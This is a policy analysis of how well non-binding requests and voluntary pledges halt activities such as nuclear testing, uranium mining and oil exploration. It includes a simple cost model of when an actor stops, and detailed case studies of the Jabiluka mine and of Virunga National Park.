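# How well non-binding requests and voluntary pauses halt high-stakes activity

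## What these requests and pledges are, and how to tell whether one worked

Governments, international bodies and campaign groups often ask a company or a state to stop a profitable activity that they have no legal power to stop. Sometimes the company or state complies. Sometimes it announces a halt before anyone has asked, or promises to halt later if some danger appears. Such requests and pledges have covered mines, oil fields, dams, fishing nets, soybeans and, more recently, the training of AI models. How often the activity then stops, for how long, and why are factual questions, but they are harder to answer than they look, mostly because an actor can do exactly what others asked for unrelated reasons.

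A non-binding request is a call to stop or suspend an activity, made by a body that cannot legally compel or punish the recipient. One example is the United Nations General Assembly's call for an end to large driftnets on the high seas. A voluntary pause is a suspension that an actor announces or carries out without being legally required to, such as an AI developer halting a training run after an accident. A conditional pledge is a promise to stop if a stated condition is met, such as a developer's promise not to continue with a model that crosses a certain threshold of danger.

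Treaties differ in law from requests and voluntary pledges. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. The United Nations Charter provides for both binding and non-binding measures. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, "may make recommendations", which the United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) describes as non-binding. Members have agreed, however, to carry out the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council. They have also agreed to comply with the rulings of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in any case to which they are a party.

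In practice the line is less sharp. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The summary of the Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* reports that in June the judges issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped radioactive fall-out on the two countries. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, sent nobody to the hearings, and tested again that summer and the next. Over several months of 1974, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. The Court found, by nine votes to six, that it had nothing left to decide because those announcements had bound France. A state can take on a legal obligation by publicly declaring what it will do, if it intends the declaration to bind it, even if nobody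 gave anything in return or formally accepted the promise.

The court order failed to stop France's tests. A final judgment might not have done much better, because if France had ignored it, the winner could have taken it to the Security Council, where France has a veto. The court did rule that France's voluntary announcement was legally binding, but that ruling concerns declarations by states and does not make a company's press release binding.

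### Compliance and effect

Compliance means the actor does what others asked, or what it promised, whatever its reason. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the request or pledge.

France stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as New Zealand wanted, but it is much less clear whether New Zealand's lawsuit had any effect. When France first announced the change, in June 1974, it said that "the stage reached in carrying out the French nuclear defence programme" now allowed it to test underground. If that was the real reason, France would have stopped atmospheric tests at about the same time without the lawsuit. But governments have obvious motives for denying that foreign pressure moved them, so the statement doesn't settle the question.

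Compliance and effectiveness can each occur without the other. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the international whaling treaties as a case of compliance without effect. For most of their history, they set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Whalers kept within the quotas almost perfectly, at least according to the catches they reported (the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures), but the quotas saved hardly any whales. Something similar happened with pollution treaties when the Soviet economy collapsed. Factories closed and discharges fell, so the successor states complied perfectly with rules they had done nothing to implement.

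Speed limits and air-quality standards can have an effect even when they aren't met, so measuring only compliance would count them as failures. Most drivers break speed limits but still drive more slowly than they otherwise would. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% within months, though most of the fast drivers came from out of state. Los Angeles has missed the American air-quality standard for decades, but the number of days a year on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 to an estimated fewer than 60 by 1999.

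Judging whether a request worked requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Occasionally a natural experiment like Montana's provides one, but usually the estimate is an informed guess. Plans and budgets from before the request can improve the guess, and so can the behaviour of similar actors who weren't asked to stop. Timing also helps a little. A halt that comes just after a price crash or a lender's withdrawal is less likely to have been caused by a request made five years earlier.

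### Why a kept promise can mean little

By the mid-1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with hardly any enforcement. They argued that states usually lapse because of vague wording, a lack of means or upheaval at home, so advice, money and openness work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the finding but rejected the conclusions the group drew from it.

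They give the example of a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The counts are about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that her own orchestras have probably switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance might mean that states keep whatever they sign, or equally that they sign only what they can keep without trying.

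A count of violations leaves out how much a treaty demands. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many famous agreements are shallow by this measure. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at about the number that each side already had or was building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

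The more an agreement demands, the stronger the punishment for breaking it must be. In one model, two states each start with a tariff of 100% and agree to cut it, and each can punish cheating only by returning to high tariffs. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut holds if each side expects two periods of punishment for cheating. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest cut that holds is about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is not specific to tariffs.

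From 1954 to 1978, for example, an international limit on how much oil tankers could dump at sea did little, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal level. Governments then switched to requiring a particular kind of ballast tank. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tank, and a port can detain a ship that lacks the certificate, which costs the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry.

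There are two objections to the argument. Downs and colleagues concede the first, which is that it applies only where actors gain by cheating while others cooperate, and it is hard to observe how common such situations are. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The second objection is that non-binding commitments have sometimes done more than binding ones. States that worry about breaking international law may promise more when the commitment isn't legally binding. Raustiala describes non-binding agreements on North Sea pollution that set plain percentage cuts, were far more ambitious than the binding rules for the same sea, and worked fairly well. In the 1980s a treaty obliged European states to freeze their nitrogen oxide emissions, while a smaller group made a non-binding promise to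 cut theirs by 30%. Detailed case studies suggest that the members of that group cut more than they would have without the promise.

Raustiala calls this evidence only suggestive. The soft commitments seem to work best where senior politicians review progress regularly, and perhaps only among liberal democracies. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, is more doubtful and considers the record that supports soft enforcement of environmental treaties misleading.

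The argument applies almost unchanged to voluntary pauses and conditional pledges, because the actor writes its own promise. A developer that promises to stop at a threshold it never expects to reach will keep its promise, but nobody will learn anything from that. Evaluations of voluntary industry programmes have the same problem, since firms choose whether to join. Requests are somewhat different because the asker chooses the terms. The asker can seek a large change in behaviour, and the likelier failure is a refusal. But askers also have reputations to protect, so some will ask mainly for what they expect to get.

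### What can happen

A request or pledge to halt an activity can have several outcomes. In a permanent halt, the activity ends and does not resume. In a delay, it resumes, or begins later than planned. These two look identical until enough time has passed, so some apparent permanent halts may turn out to be delays. In a partial halt, only some of the activity ends, perhaps at one site out of three or at one stage of the work. In leakage, the halted activity moves to another place, product or actor. In a refusal, the actor carries on as before.

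One case can fall under several of these. France permanently stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but moved the tests underground. That was close to complete success for New Zealand, which wanted an end to the fall-out, but a failure for anyone who wanted France to stop developing nuclear weapons.

### When an actor stops

For a treaty to hold, Downs and colleagues point out, the punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain by cheating. What a fair penalty would be doesn't enter into it, and neither does the amount of harm done to everybody else. The same reasoning gives a rule for requests and pledges. An actor stops if

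$$R + I + H > P + L$$

where

- *R* is reputational pressure, the loss it expects among customers, staff, voters or the public if it carries on;
- *I* is institutional pressure, the loss it expects from lenders, investors, trading partners, courts, regulators or membership bodies if it carries on;
- *H* is any harm that it would itself suffer from the activity;
- *P* is the profit it forgoes by stopping;
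- *L* is the business it loses to rivals that carry on.

All five are expected values, so a one-in-four chance of losing a loan worth 200 counts as a loss of 50. For a state, "profit" includes anything it wants from the activity, such as tax revenue, electricity or a working bomb.

The request is not itself a term in the inequality, so it can matter only by changing one of the terms. Raustiala's examples include several ways of doing so. In the European agreements on acid rain, published targets let British campaigners measure their own government's performance, which is reputational pressure. Germany learned from the joint monitoring programme that acid rain was damaging Germany too, which changed *H*. Institutional pressure could come from outside the body that made the request. When five countries, including Russia and Ukraine, reported in 1995 that they were falling short of the Montreal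 Protocol, the committee that handles breaches could do little more than discuss their plans with them. But the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that was helping to pay for compliance, refused money for new projects until the committee had approved those plans. By 1998 all five were moving towards full compliance.

The last term, *L*, depends on what other people do. In fishing, for example, holding back leaves more fish for others. Downs and colleagues write that under the old international fisheries commissions, states saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other states were likely to flout.

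Suppose a firm would give up a profit of 60 by stopping. It would lose another 90 to its rivals if they carried on, but only 10 if they stopped too, because a few outsiders would remain. All the pressure on it to stop adds up to 100.

| | Cost of stopping | Cost of carrying on | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on | 60 + 90 = 150 | 100 | carries on |
| Rivals stop | 60 + 10 = 70 | 100 | stops |

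Suppose the rivals are in the same position. If everyone is carrying on, a firm that stops alone ends up 50 worse off, so nobody stops. If everyone has stopped, a firm that starts again alone ends up 30 worse off, so nobody starts. Both situations are stable under the same pressure of 100. Game theorists call this an assurance game. An observer who saw only the firms carrying on would probably conclude that the pressure was too weak to matter, while one who saw only the pause would attribute it entirely to the pressure.

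This holds for any pressure between 70 and 150. Above 150 the firm stops regardless of what its rivals do, and below 70 it carries on regardless. The case below 70 is the prisoner's dilemma that Downs and colleagues had in mind, in which each player does better by cheating even though all would do better if none did.

Within the middle range, a joint pledge can shift the whole group from one stable outcome to the other without adding any pressure, because it changes what each firm expects the others to do. Once the firm believes that its rivals will stop, its estimate of its loss to them falls from 90 to 10. If it thinks the probability that they will carry on is *p*, its average loss from stopping is 70 + 80*p*, which is less than 100 only when *p* is below 0.375. So the firm must think there is more than a five-eighths chance that the others will stop. A firm takes little risk by pledging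 "we stop if you do", but the firms still need a way to check whether the others have stopped.

A joint pledge of this kind needs no extra penalty, because once the others stop, stopping is also in each firm's interest. But the pledge is fragile. If the forgone profit rises from 60 to 95, as it might in a growing industry, stopping costs the firm 105 even when every rival keeps its word. The firm then leaves unless somebody adds a penalty of more than 5. One large rival outside the pledge can have the same effect. If it takes 50 of the firm's business, stopping costs 110.

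The example simplifies a good deal. It holds pressure constant, although the last firm still going would probably attract far more pressure than one firm among many. Nobody can read the five terms off a real company's accounts, but one can usually establish roughly how large each was and when it changed. That is often enough to distinguish a request that changed one of the terms from one that happened to precede a halt.

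Nine cases, from a uranium mine in Australia to the pauses that AI developers carried out in 2026, can be compared on that basis by asking the same questions about each. Who made the request, and did they have any standing with the actor they addressed? What did that actor stand to lose, in money or otherwise, and how far did the request depart from what it already planned? Who else could do the activity if that actor stopped? What pressure backed the request, and who applied it? What was the outcome, both at the time and later, and what happened elsewhere?

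## The Jabiluka uranium mine in Australia

Jabiluka is a uranium deposit in Australia's Northern Territory. Kakadu National Park, a World Heritage site, surrounds the deposit, but the deposit is not legally part of the park. In 1998 the World Heritage Committee, the 21 elected states that make decisions under UNESCO's 1972 World Heritage Convention, asked Australia to suspend construction of a mine there. Australia refused. The deposit has never been mined, however, and in 2024 the authorities declined to renew the mining lease. This outcome went far beyond the suspension the Committee had asked for, but the request probably had little to do with it.

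### How the Committee applies pressure

Mattez (2024), in *Indigenous Advocacy and the Compliance Mechanisms of the World Heritage Convention*, describes three increasingly severe measures. The mildest and most used is monitoring. A country with a threatened site reports on the site's state of conservation, and the Committee may send a mission of experts. The Committee then adopts a decision, which may request further reports, studies or a halt to some work. If the site's value is still at risk, the Committee can place it on the List of World Heritage in Danger, or Danger List. As a last resort, it can remove the site from the World Heritage List, which it had done only three times in half a century.

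None of this carries a fine. The Danger List is supposed to attract help for a site, but governments dread it, and Mattez quotes a Thai delegate who called it a punishment. Most of the 56 sites on the list when she wrote were in war zones in Africa and the Middle East, and no rich democracy wants to appear beside them because of a mine it has licensed. The Committee can therefore threaten a government's reputation but can do little else to it directly. It also often makes requests without going on to list the site. From 2015 it repeatedly examined Wood Buffalo National Park in Canada, where an indigenous nation blamed dams and mining for poisoned water. The Committee kept asking for plans but never put the park on the Danger List, although the park's condition did not improve.

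How binding the Committee's requests are depends on the meaning of "binding". As a treaty, the Convention binds its members, and Mattez counts the Committee's decisions among their obligations. Lazare Eloundou Assomo, director of UNESCO's World Heritage Centre, told Korean reporters in July 2026 that a state commits to implementing the Committee's decisions when it nominates a site. But he also said "We do not have a system of obliging", according to Jin, in *Unesco World Heritage Centre director urges preservation of Jongmyo amid development dispute*. He said, for example, that a decision calling on Japan to present the history of forced labour at its Sado mine does not legally compel Japan to take any specific action.

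These statements are compatible because a state that ignores the Committee may well be breaking a promise, but the Committee cannot make it keep that promise. The Convention itself says that it fully respects the sovereignty of the states where the sites lie. For this report's purposes, a request to stop a mine is therefore non-binding. The request also goes to a government, while a company that is not a party to the Convention usually does the mining.

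### The mine and its opponents

Markovic (2026), a Federal Court judge, sets out the history of the lease in *North Limited v Zentree Investments Limited*. In 1982 the Northern Land Council, which acts for Aboriginal landowners in the region, consented to mining at Jabiluka, and the Northern Territory government granted a 42-year lease. Energy Resources of Australia (ERA) took over the lease in 1991. ERA also ran the neighbouring Ranger uranium mine, which had been producing since 1980.

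Jabiluka's fate followed Australian elections fairly closely. A Labor government shelved the project in 1983 and a conservative coalition revived it in 1996, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Indigenous land protected from uranium mining once and for all* (2024). The federal government approved the mine in August 1997.

The traditional owners, the Mirarr, opposed the mine. The Land Council's 1982 consent was still legally valid, but the Mirarr felt they had been pushed aside in the negotiations, as Parliament of Australia's *The rights of traditional owners* (1999) records. They petitioned UNESCO and called for protesters, who blockaded the site for eight months in 1998. Mining Weekly's *Jabiluka uranium mine to close after Australia rejects bid from Rio Tinto* reports 500 arrests. ERA nevertheless began work in June 1998 on the decline, a sloping tunnel down to the ore.

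A UNESCO mission visited Kakadu from 26 October to 1 November. It judged that the mine threatened the park's natural value and its owners' living culture, and made 16 recommendations.

### What the Committee asked for

The World Heritage Committee took up the mission's report in Kyoto a month later. Its *Decision on Kakadu National Park* (1998) expressed "grave concern at the ascertained and potential dangers" to the park. It noted that experts disagreed about how water would move through the site, what severe storms would do, and how safely ERA could store ore and mining waste. It asked Australia for a detailed report by 15 April 1999 and for a scientific review, which an independent panel would check. It also called a special session for July 1999 to decide whether to immediately put Kakadu on the Danger List.

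The request for a voluntary suspension came alongside those paragraphs, not in them, and accounts of it differ slightly. The anti-nuclear network WISE, in *Australia will reject demand Unesco to halt Jabiluka*, reported that the Committee had unanimously asked Australia to stop construction immediately, until the next meeting of the Committee's Bureau, a smaller steering group. Davis (1998), in *UN decision a win for anti-Jabiluka campaign*, wrote that the halt was to last until the Committee's final decision. In both accounts, the Committee wanted a pause of some months while experts studied the risks, and did not ask Australia to abandon the mine.

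Australia rejected the request within days and promised a "comprehensive rebuttal" of the Committee's criticisms, according to the Financial Times' *Canberra refuses to halt mine* (1998). It did undertake that for six months there would be no uranium mining, no start on a mill to process the ore, and no export permit. Downs and colleagues would call this undertaking shallow, because Australia was not in a position to do these things anyway. ERA was still tunnelling towards the ore, and a Senate inquiry found in 1999 that the mill still needed substantial redesign and further assessment.

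The refusal is a little surprising, because a short pause would have cost ERA less than the size of the deposit suggests. Jabiluka is one of the largest and richest undeveloped uranium deposits in the world, and the inquiry put the cost of the construction then in progress at hundreds of millions of dollars. But uranium sold for only about US$10 a pound in the late 1990s, and the ore would still be there in six months. ERA held the only lease, so no competitor could take the deposit while it waited. ERA mainly risked paying idle crews and seeing a temporary halt become permanent. The government was also defending the principle that Australia, not a committee of other states, decides what happens on Australian land.

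### The company stops, and the Committee backs down

ERA kept digging for another five and a half months. On 11 May 1999 it announced that it would suspend work on the tunnel from 18 May "for technical and scheduling reasons". *Jabiluka* (Green, 1999), an article in a left-wing weekly that campaigned against the mine, quotes the company as saying that the suspension had nothing to do with its negotiations with the Mirarr. The company added that the halt happened to meet the Mirarr's condition for discussing a cultural heritage plan, which the Committee wanted completed. By then the tunnel had reached the edge of a sacred site.

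Australia did not honour the request. ERA did part of what was requested, but late, and gave another reason for doing it. The company's explanation may be true, since there was little point in hurrying to reach the ore without an approved mill. But the halt came eight weeks before the Committee was to vote on the Danger List, and ERA would have been unlikely to announce that it was giving in after months of working "in defiance of the committee", as Down To Earth put it in *Forced to halt* (1999).

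Before the vote, the Committee's expert advisers firmly opposed the mine. ICOMOS, the international body of conservation professionals that advises on cultural sites, wanted all work to stop, including work on the tunnel. The Senate inquiry went further, recommending that the Committee list Kakadu without Australia's consent and that the mine not proceed at all (Parliament of Australia, 1999). Government senators dissented and found no threat to the park.

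Australia lobbied hard against a listing, and on 12 July, in Paris, the Committee voted not to put Kakadu on the Danger List. Only Cuba argued for listing, according to *World Heritage Committee caves in on Kakadu* (Green, 1999). The Committee said it still had "significant reservations" about the science. Part of the dispute was whether it could list a site against a government's wishes. The Convention refers to consulting the state, and Mattez reports that legal scholars generally think consent is unnecessary, but Canada and the United States backed the view that sovereignty required it. In Cairns in 2000, the Committee concluded that Jabiluka should not threaten Kakadu, a finding reported to the mining industry in *Jabiluka should not threaten Kakadu, says World Heritage Committee*.

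By the end of 2000, the Committee had asked for a halt and been refused. It had also raised its strongest practical threat, then declined to use it. If its pressure had been the only obstacle to the mine, ERA could have gone ahead.

### Why nobody mined the deposit

One obstacle was where to mill the ore. ERA could have used its existing mill at Ranger, but the Mirarr would not agree. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Environmental impact assessment* (1999), their opposition left a new mill at Jabiluka as the only viable option, and scientists were unsure whether that could be made environmentally acceptable. With uranium at US$10 a pound, a second mill was a poor investment even if the government approved it.

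In 1999, Australia also promised the Committee that Jabiluka would not reach full production until Ranger was winding down, so that the two mines would never run at full scale together. This was a more serious promise than the six-month one, since ERA went on mining at Ranger until 2012. But a company with one working mill, facing a weak market, might well have mined the two deposits one after the other anyway.

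In August 2000 the mining group Rio Tinto acquired a majority of ERA. Talks with the Mirarr followed, and after nearly three years the parties signed an agreement in February 2005. It barred ERA from developing Jabiluka, or applying for permission to do so, without the traditional owners' approval. The owners had to consent as a group, and at least six senior members had to sign a record of their consent. A lawyer had to confirm that the owners had received independent advice, and the Land Council had to confirm that they had decided in their traditional way. ERA also agreed to fill in the tunnel. In return the Mirarr and the Land Council gave up certain payments they said ERA owed them.

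Markovic describes the result as effectively a veto. A court could enforce it by indefinitely barring ERA from mining, cancelling any permit it had obtained without consent, and awarding damages. The Committee had never had any of those powers. ERA was still interested in the deposit, and said on the day of the signing that it would like to develop Jabiluka and hoped to find a way forward with the owners.

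The spot price of uranium rose from a little over US$20 a pound when the parties signed the agreement in 2005 to more than US$130 by the middle of 2007. The Mirarr did not consent to mining, and ERA did not mine. Low prices probably help to explain why ERA was willing to sign, but they can't explain why Jabiluka stayed shut after prices rose.

### The end of the lease

ERA stopped processing ore at Ranger in January 2021, when its authority to do so expired, and began cleaning up the site. In March 2024 it applied to renew the Jabiluka lease for ten years. It said it had no plans to mine and that renewal was the best way to preserve the Mirarr's veto, according to World Nuclear News' *No extension to Jabiluka mineral lease*. This argument had some merit, because the veto came from a contract with the leaseholder. If the lease lapsed, a later government might offer the deposit to a company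 that had no such agreement with the Mirarr.

The Mirarr still opposed renewal, and on 26 July 2024 the Northern Territory refused it on the federal government's advice. The federal resources minister, Madeleine King, acknowledged ERA's argument in her letter but wrote that the Mirarr strongly objected and were unlikely to consent within ten years. She therefore saw little prospect of anyone mining the site in that time. To close the gap ERA had pointed to, the Territory announced that it would reserve the area from all mining, and the federal government said it would add the land to Kakadu National Park.

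Soon after the refusal, another uranium company, Boss Energy, withdrew an offer of A$550 million for the deposit, according to Mining Weekly's *ERA sues Resources Minister after lease for Jabiluka uranium deposit not renewed*. Investors had evidently still seen value in the deposit because they thought the Mirarr might one day change their minds, or that the veto might not last.

ERA sued on 6 August 2024, five days before the lease was due to expire, and argued that the governments had treated it unfairly in reaching the decision. The court suspended the refusal until it could hear the case, which kept the lease alive. Rio Tinto said it would not challenge the decision and set about buying out ERA's remaining shareholders, some of whom had been hoping for a mine. In May 2025 the court cancelled the hearing of the lease case, and ERA was still waiting for a ruling on the buyout in March 2026,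 according to Finance News Network's *Energy Resources of Australia Provides March Quarter Operations Update* (2026). On 5 June 2026 Markovic approved the buyout at 0.2 cents a share. The refusal was still suspended at that date, so the lease technically remained in force, but Rio Tinto was about to own all of ERA and did not want to use the lease.

### How much the request contributed

Mattez thinks the Committee was an effective ally that gave the Mirarr leverage over the government and the mining industry. Her account rests partly on the mistaken claim that the Australian government suspended construction after the 1998 mission. The government refused to suspend it, and the company stopped work the following May.

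A weaker version of her claim is easier to defend. Australia would not have lobbied the Committee so hard in 1999 if it had thought a Danger listing would do it no harm. Even Green (1999), in *Jabiluka World Heritage decision soon*, expected the government and ERA to ignore a listing but thought it would embarrass them enormously. The Mirarr's own organisation credits the reversal of the works and the 2005 agreement to an international campaign, of which the appeal to UNESCO was a large part. That campaign also reached ERA's owners. Supporters of the Mirarr were still raising Jabiluka at Rio Tinto's annual meeting in London in 2022, when Rio Tinto badly needed to repair its relations with Aboriginal people after destroying ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia two years earlier. Some of the reputational pressure on Rio Tinto probably goes back to Kyoto, though nobody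 can say how much.

The evidence against the Committee's influence is more direct. The blockade and the dispute over the mill both began before the Committee asked for anything, and the mill dispute continued after the Committee backed down. The 2005 agreement was binding under Australian contract law. In the reasons Markovic quotes, King based the 2024 refusal of the lease on the Mirarr's objection and did not mention the Committee. *Kakadu National Park World Heritage Site*, a study of the debate between 1997 and 2003, found that the Committee and its Bureau had spent an unusually large amount of time and money on Kakadu, so a lack of effort does not explain the request's failure.

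The request itself probably delayed construction by a few weeks at most, if ERA brought its suspension forward to look better before the July vote. The wider World Heritage dispute may have had more effect, by making the mine notorious and strengthening the Mirarr's position in the negotiations that produced the veto. But the Mirarr could have kept the ore out of Ranger's mill without UNESCO's help. If they had let ERA use the mill, the mine would have been far cheaper to open and very likely operating by the time the uranium price reached US$130.

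## Oil exploration in Virunga National Park

Virunga National Park, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), is Africa's oldest national park and home to mountain gorillas. It became a World Heritage site in 1979 and has been on the Danger List since 1994, mainly because of war. After the Congolese government granted oil permits covering much of the park, the World Heritage Committee repeatedly asked it to cancel them, but it did not. The British company Soco International, the only one exploring there, promised in June 2014 not to drill and gave up its licence the next year. At Jabiluka, both the government and the company had resisted the Committee. In Virunga only the company gave way, so the government could still license another one.

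### The permits and the requests to cancel them

In 2006 the government allocated 85% of the park as oil concessions, according to *Virunga oil permits should be cancelled, UNESCO rules* by WWF, the conservation group that later became the main opponent of the oil company Soco. *SOCO gives up oil license in protected DRC park* (Graeber, 2015) dates Soco's production-sharing agreement to the same year. Under such an agreement, a company pays for exploration and, if it finds oil, recovers its costs before sharing the rest with the state. Soco's area, Block V, included part of Lake Edward, and about half of the block lay inside the park. The French company Total held another permit in the park.

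The World Heritage Committee held that oil exploration was incompatible with World Heritage status at any site. By 2011 the government had suspended exploration in the park until it completed a study of the likely environmental effects. In its decision on the park that year, *Virunga National Park*, the Committee welcomed the suspension but urged the government to cancel the permits altogether. The Committee was right to press for cancellation, because the suspension did not prevent Soco from carrying out a seismic survey on Lake Edward in 2014. Such a survey maps the rock by sending sound waves through it, and is the first thing an oil company would want to do. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a record of the dispute, Soco said it was doing the survey on behalf of the government and that this was not actual oil exploration.

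In June 2013 the Committee again asked the DRC to cancel the oil permits (WWF, *World Heritage Committee requests cancelation of Virunga oil permits*, 2013), but they stayed in place. The Committee had little left to threaten the DRC with. Australia had feared a Danger listing in 1999, but Virunga had already been on the Danger List for almost twenty years. Taking the park off the World Heritage List would have removed the main international objection to drilling there.

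### WWF's complaint and the pressure on Soco

In October 2013, WWF complained about Soco to the British National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Each government that adopts the guidelines runs such an office, which can mediate and publish its view of a company's conduct but cannot fine the company or order it to stop. WWF alleged that Soco's exploration conflicted with Congolese law and international agreements, in particular the park's World Heritage status, and put local people at risk. The World Heritage Committee had no authority over Soco, but its position on oil gave WWF a standard that it could accuse Soco of breaching.

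The office issued an initial assessment in February 2014. According to the OECD, the assessment found that Soco had not met several of its environmental obligations. SOCO International's reply, *The UK NCP's Initial Assessment does not indicate SOCO has acted inconsistently*, takes the opposite view. Soco may be right, since an initial assessment normally decides only whether a complaint deserves further examination. Either way, the office offered to mediate, and Soco faced months more of public dispute if it refused.

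Soco was also under pressure from the British government, UNESCO and a number of public figures, who condemned the exploration. An abridged press report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Soco halts oil exploration in Africa's Virunga national park* attributes the company's retreat mainly to them. A documentary about the park, later nominated for an Oscar, made the dispute known to people who had never heard of Soco. The Committee was also about to meet in Doha, and WWF's *UNESCO warns against Virunga oil exploration* describes a draft decision that urged governments to do their utmost to stop companies based on their territory from damaging World Heritage sites. Soco was based in Britain, so this request applied to the British government.

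It is harder to tell how much investors mattered. When UNESCO (2014) welcomed Soco's retreat, it mentioned that investment banks were using the exclusion of World Heritage sites as a criterion. That would worry any oil company that needs to borrow, but it doesn't establish that a lender or shareholder threatened Soco. In a later study, UNESCO (2025) and several partners, including the Church of England's pension fund, credited "sustained civil society pressure" with moving Soco and Total. UNESCO and its partners wanted to persuade investors that investors have influence over such companies, so they had good reason to credit investors if they could.

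### What Soco promised

Soco and WWF announced their agreement on 11 June 2014, and WWF dropped its complaint in return. The announcement came four days before the Doha meeting began, according to IUCN (2014), the conservation union that advises the Committee on natural sites.

Soco agreed to less than the withdrawal from Virunga that newspapers reported. According to SOCO International and WWF's *Joint statement by SOCO International plc (SOCO) and WWF*, Soco would first finish its work in the park, including the seismic survey, which it expected to take about 30 days. After that it would not drill in the park, or pay anyone else to, unless both UNESCO and the Congolese government accepted that drilling was compatible with the park's World Heritage status. It would stay out of all other World Heritage sites and make sure that any work in their buffer zones did not harm them. Soco did not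 give up Block V, and it said in SOCO International's *SOCO and WWF Agree Way Forward on Future Activity in Virunga* (2014) that it would continue its local social programmes for as long as it held the licence.

So Soco finished the part of the work it had under way and promised not to do a part it had not scheduled. A few months earlier, it had told the National Contact Point that it had no plans to drill and that drilling was not yet warranted. I think calling the pledge shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, understates it, although these facts make it look that way.

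A company pays for a seismic survey because it may want to drill later, and the pledge removed most of that option's value.

Soco's promise would still let it drill if UNESCO changed its mind, which was unlikely, or if the government redrew the park's boundary so that the oil lay outside it. Soco's managers evidently had the boundary change in mind. On the day of the announcement, the head of its Congolese office wrote to the prime minister that radio reports of the company's "disengagement" from exploration in Virunga were "inaccurate". He added that Soco would know by mid-2015 whether there was anywhere worth drilling, so that the government could decide what to do next. The letter leaked, and Global Witness' *Oil-lobby antics cast more doubt on Soco’s promise to protect African park* (2014) presents it alongside remarks by Soco's deputy chief executive about nudging UNESCO into moving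 the boundary.

In Doha, the World Heritage Committee congratulated Total on its commitment to stay out of World Heritage sites but only took note of Soco's press statement. The Committee seems to have noticed that Soco's statement was not an unconditional promise.

### What Soco did next

Soco kept its promise, finishing the survey in six weeks and withdrawing its staff from the block. Petroleum Africa reported that the company would give the government its interpretation of the results and then have no further involvement. On 3 November 2015, Soco announced that it no longer held the licence. A spokesman said it had chosen not to renew when its contract ended, according to Hart Energy's *Soco no longer holds Congo block permit*.

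The pledge and the exit probably had different causes. In June 2014 oil cost more than US$110 a barrel and Soco had not finished the survey, so neither a weak market nor a disappointing result can explain the pledge. Pressure is by far the most likely reason. By November 2015 the price had fallen by more than half and Soco had the survey results. It might have given up the licence then even if nobody had campaigned against it, although a licence it had pledged not to use was hardly worth renewing.

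In January 2015 the prime minister told UNESCO that the government might seek a "minor" boundary modification to allow drilling, but this did not save the project. The World Heritage Committee replied that summer that any boundary change made for oil would have to go through the procedure for significant modifications, and that removing Lake Edward from the site would seriously damage its value. This reply was probably the Committee's most useful contribution after the pledge. Although the Committee could not stop the government from changing the park's borders under Congolese law, it could refuse to call the result compatible with World Heritage status.

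### What the state did with the park

The Congolese government still did not cancel the permits. In 2016 the World Heritage Committee regretted that the government had not even confirmed that it would grant no new ones. By then Uganda had also offered oil companies the Ngaji block, on its side of Lake Edward, and the Committee urgently asked Uganda not to grant permits for it. Oil spilled there could reach the Congolese half of the lake even if Soco kept its promise.

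The government was more forthcoming about Salonga National Park. In 2021 it told the Committee that the oil concessions overlapping the park were void and that it would leave those blocks out of future auctions. The Committee then took Salonga off the Danger List. Greenpeace Africa called for the same decision on Virunga, but in July 2022 the government put 27 oil blocks and three gas blocks up for auction, and some of them extended into Virunga. According to Cayman Mama's *Virunga Park*, the oil minister said that the president wanted to lift the population out of poverty.

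The auction attracted protests but few of the companies the government had hoped for, and the government called it off in October 2024. About half a year later, it launched a larger one. Rainforest Foundation UK's *New analysis shows extent of threat posed by new DRC oil block* (2025) counts 55 blocks, 52 of them new, in a round that brought the area under concession to more than half the country. This time the government left Virunga out after pressure from campaigners, according to Down To Earth's *World’s largest carbon sink at risk*. That was a gain for the park, but some of the threat had moved to other protected areas, which 15 of the blocks overlapped, according to GOGEL's *Oil in the Congo Basin*, an analysis from a database of oil and gas companies.

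In October 2026 the oil minister, Acacia Bandubola Mbongo, offered investors in Cape Town open blocks in several regions. They included the Albertine Graben, the stretch of rift valley that contains Lake Edward, allAfrica's *Cap-Town* (2026) reported. The graben extends well beyond the park, so the offer doesn't mean that blocks in Virunga are for sale again. But the government is revising its oil law, and leaving a park out of one auction does not prevent it from including the park in a later one. Virunga was still on the Danger List when the Committee met in July 2026.

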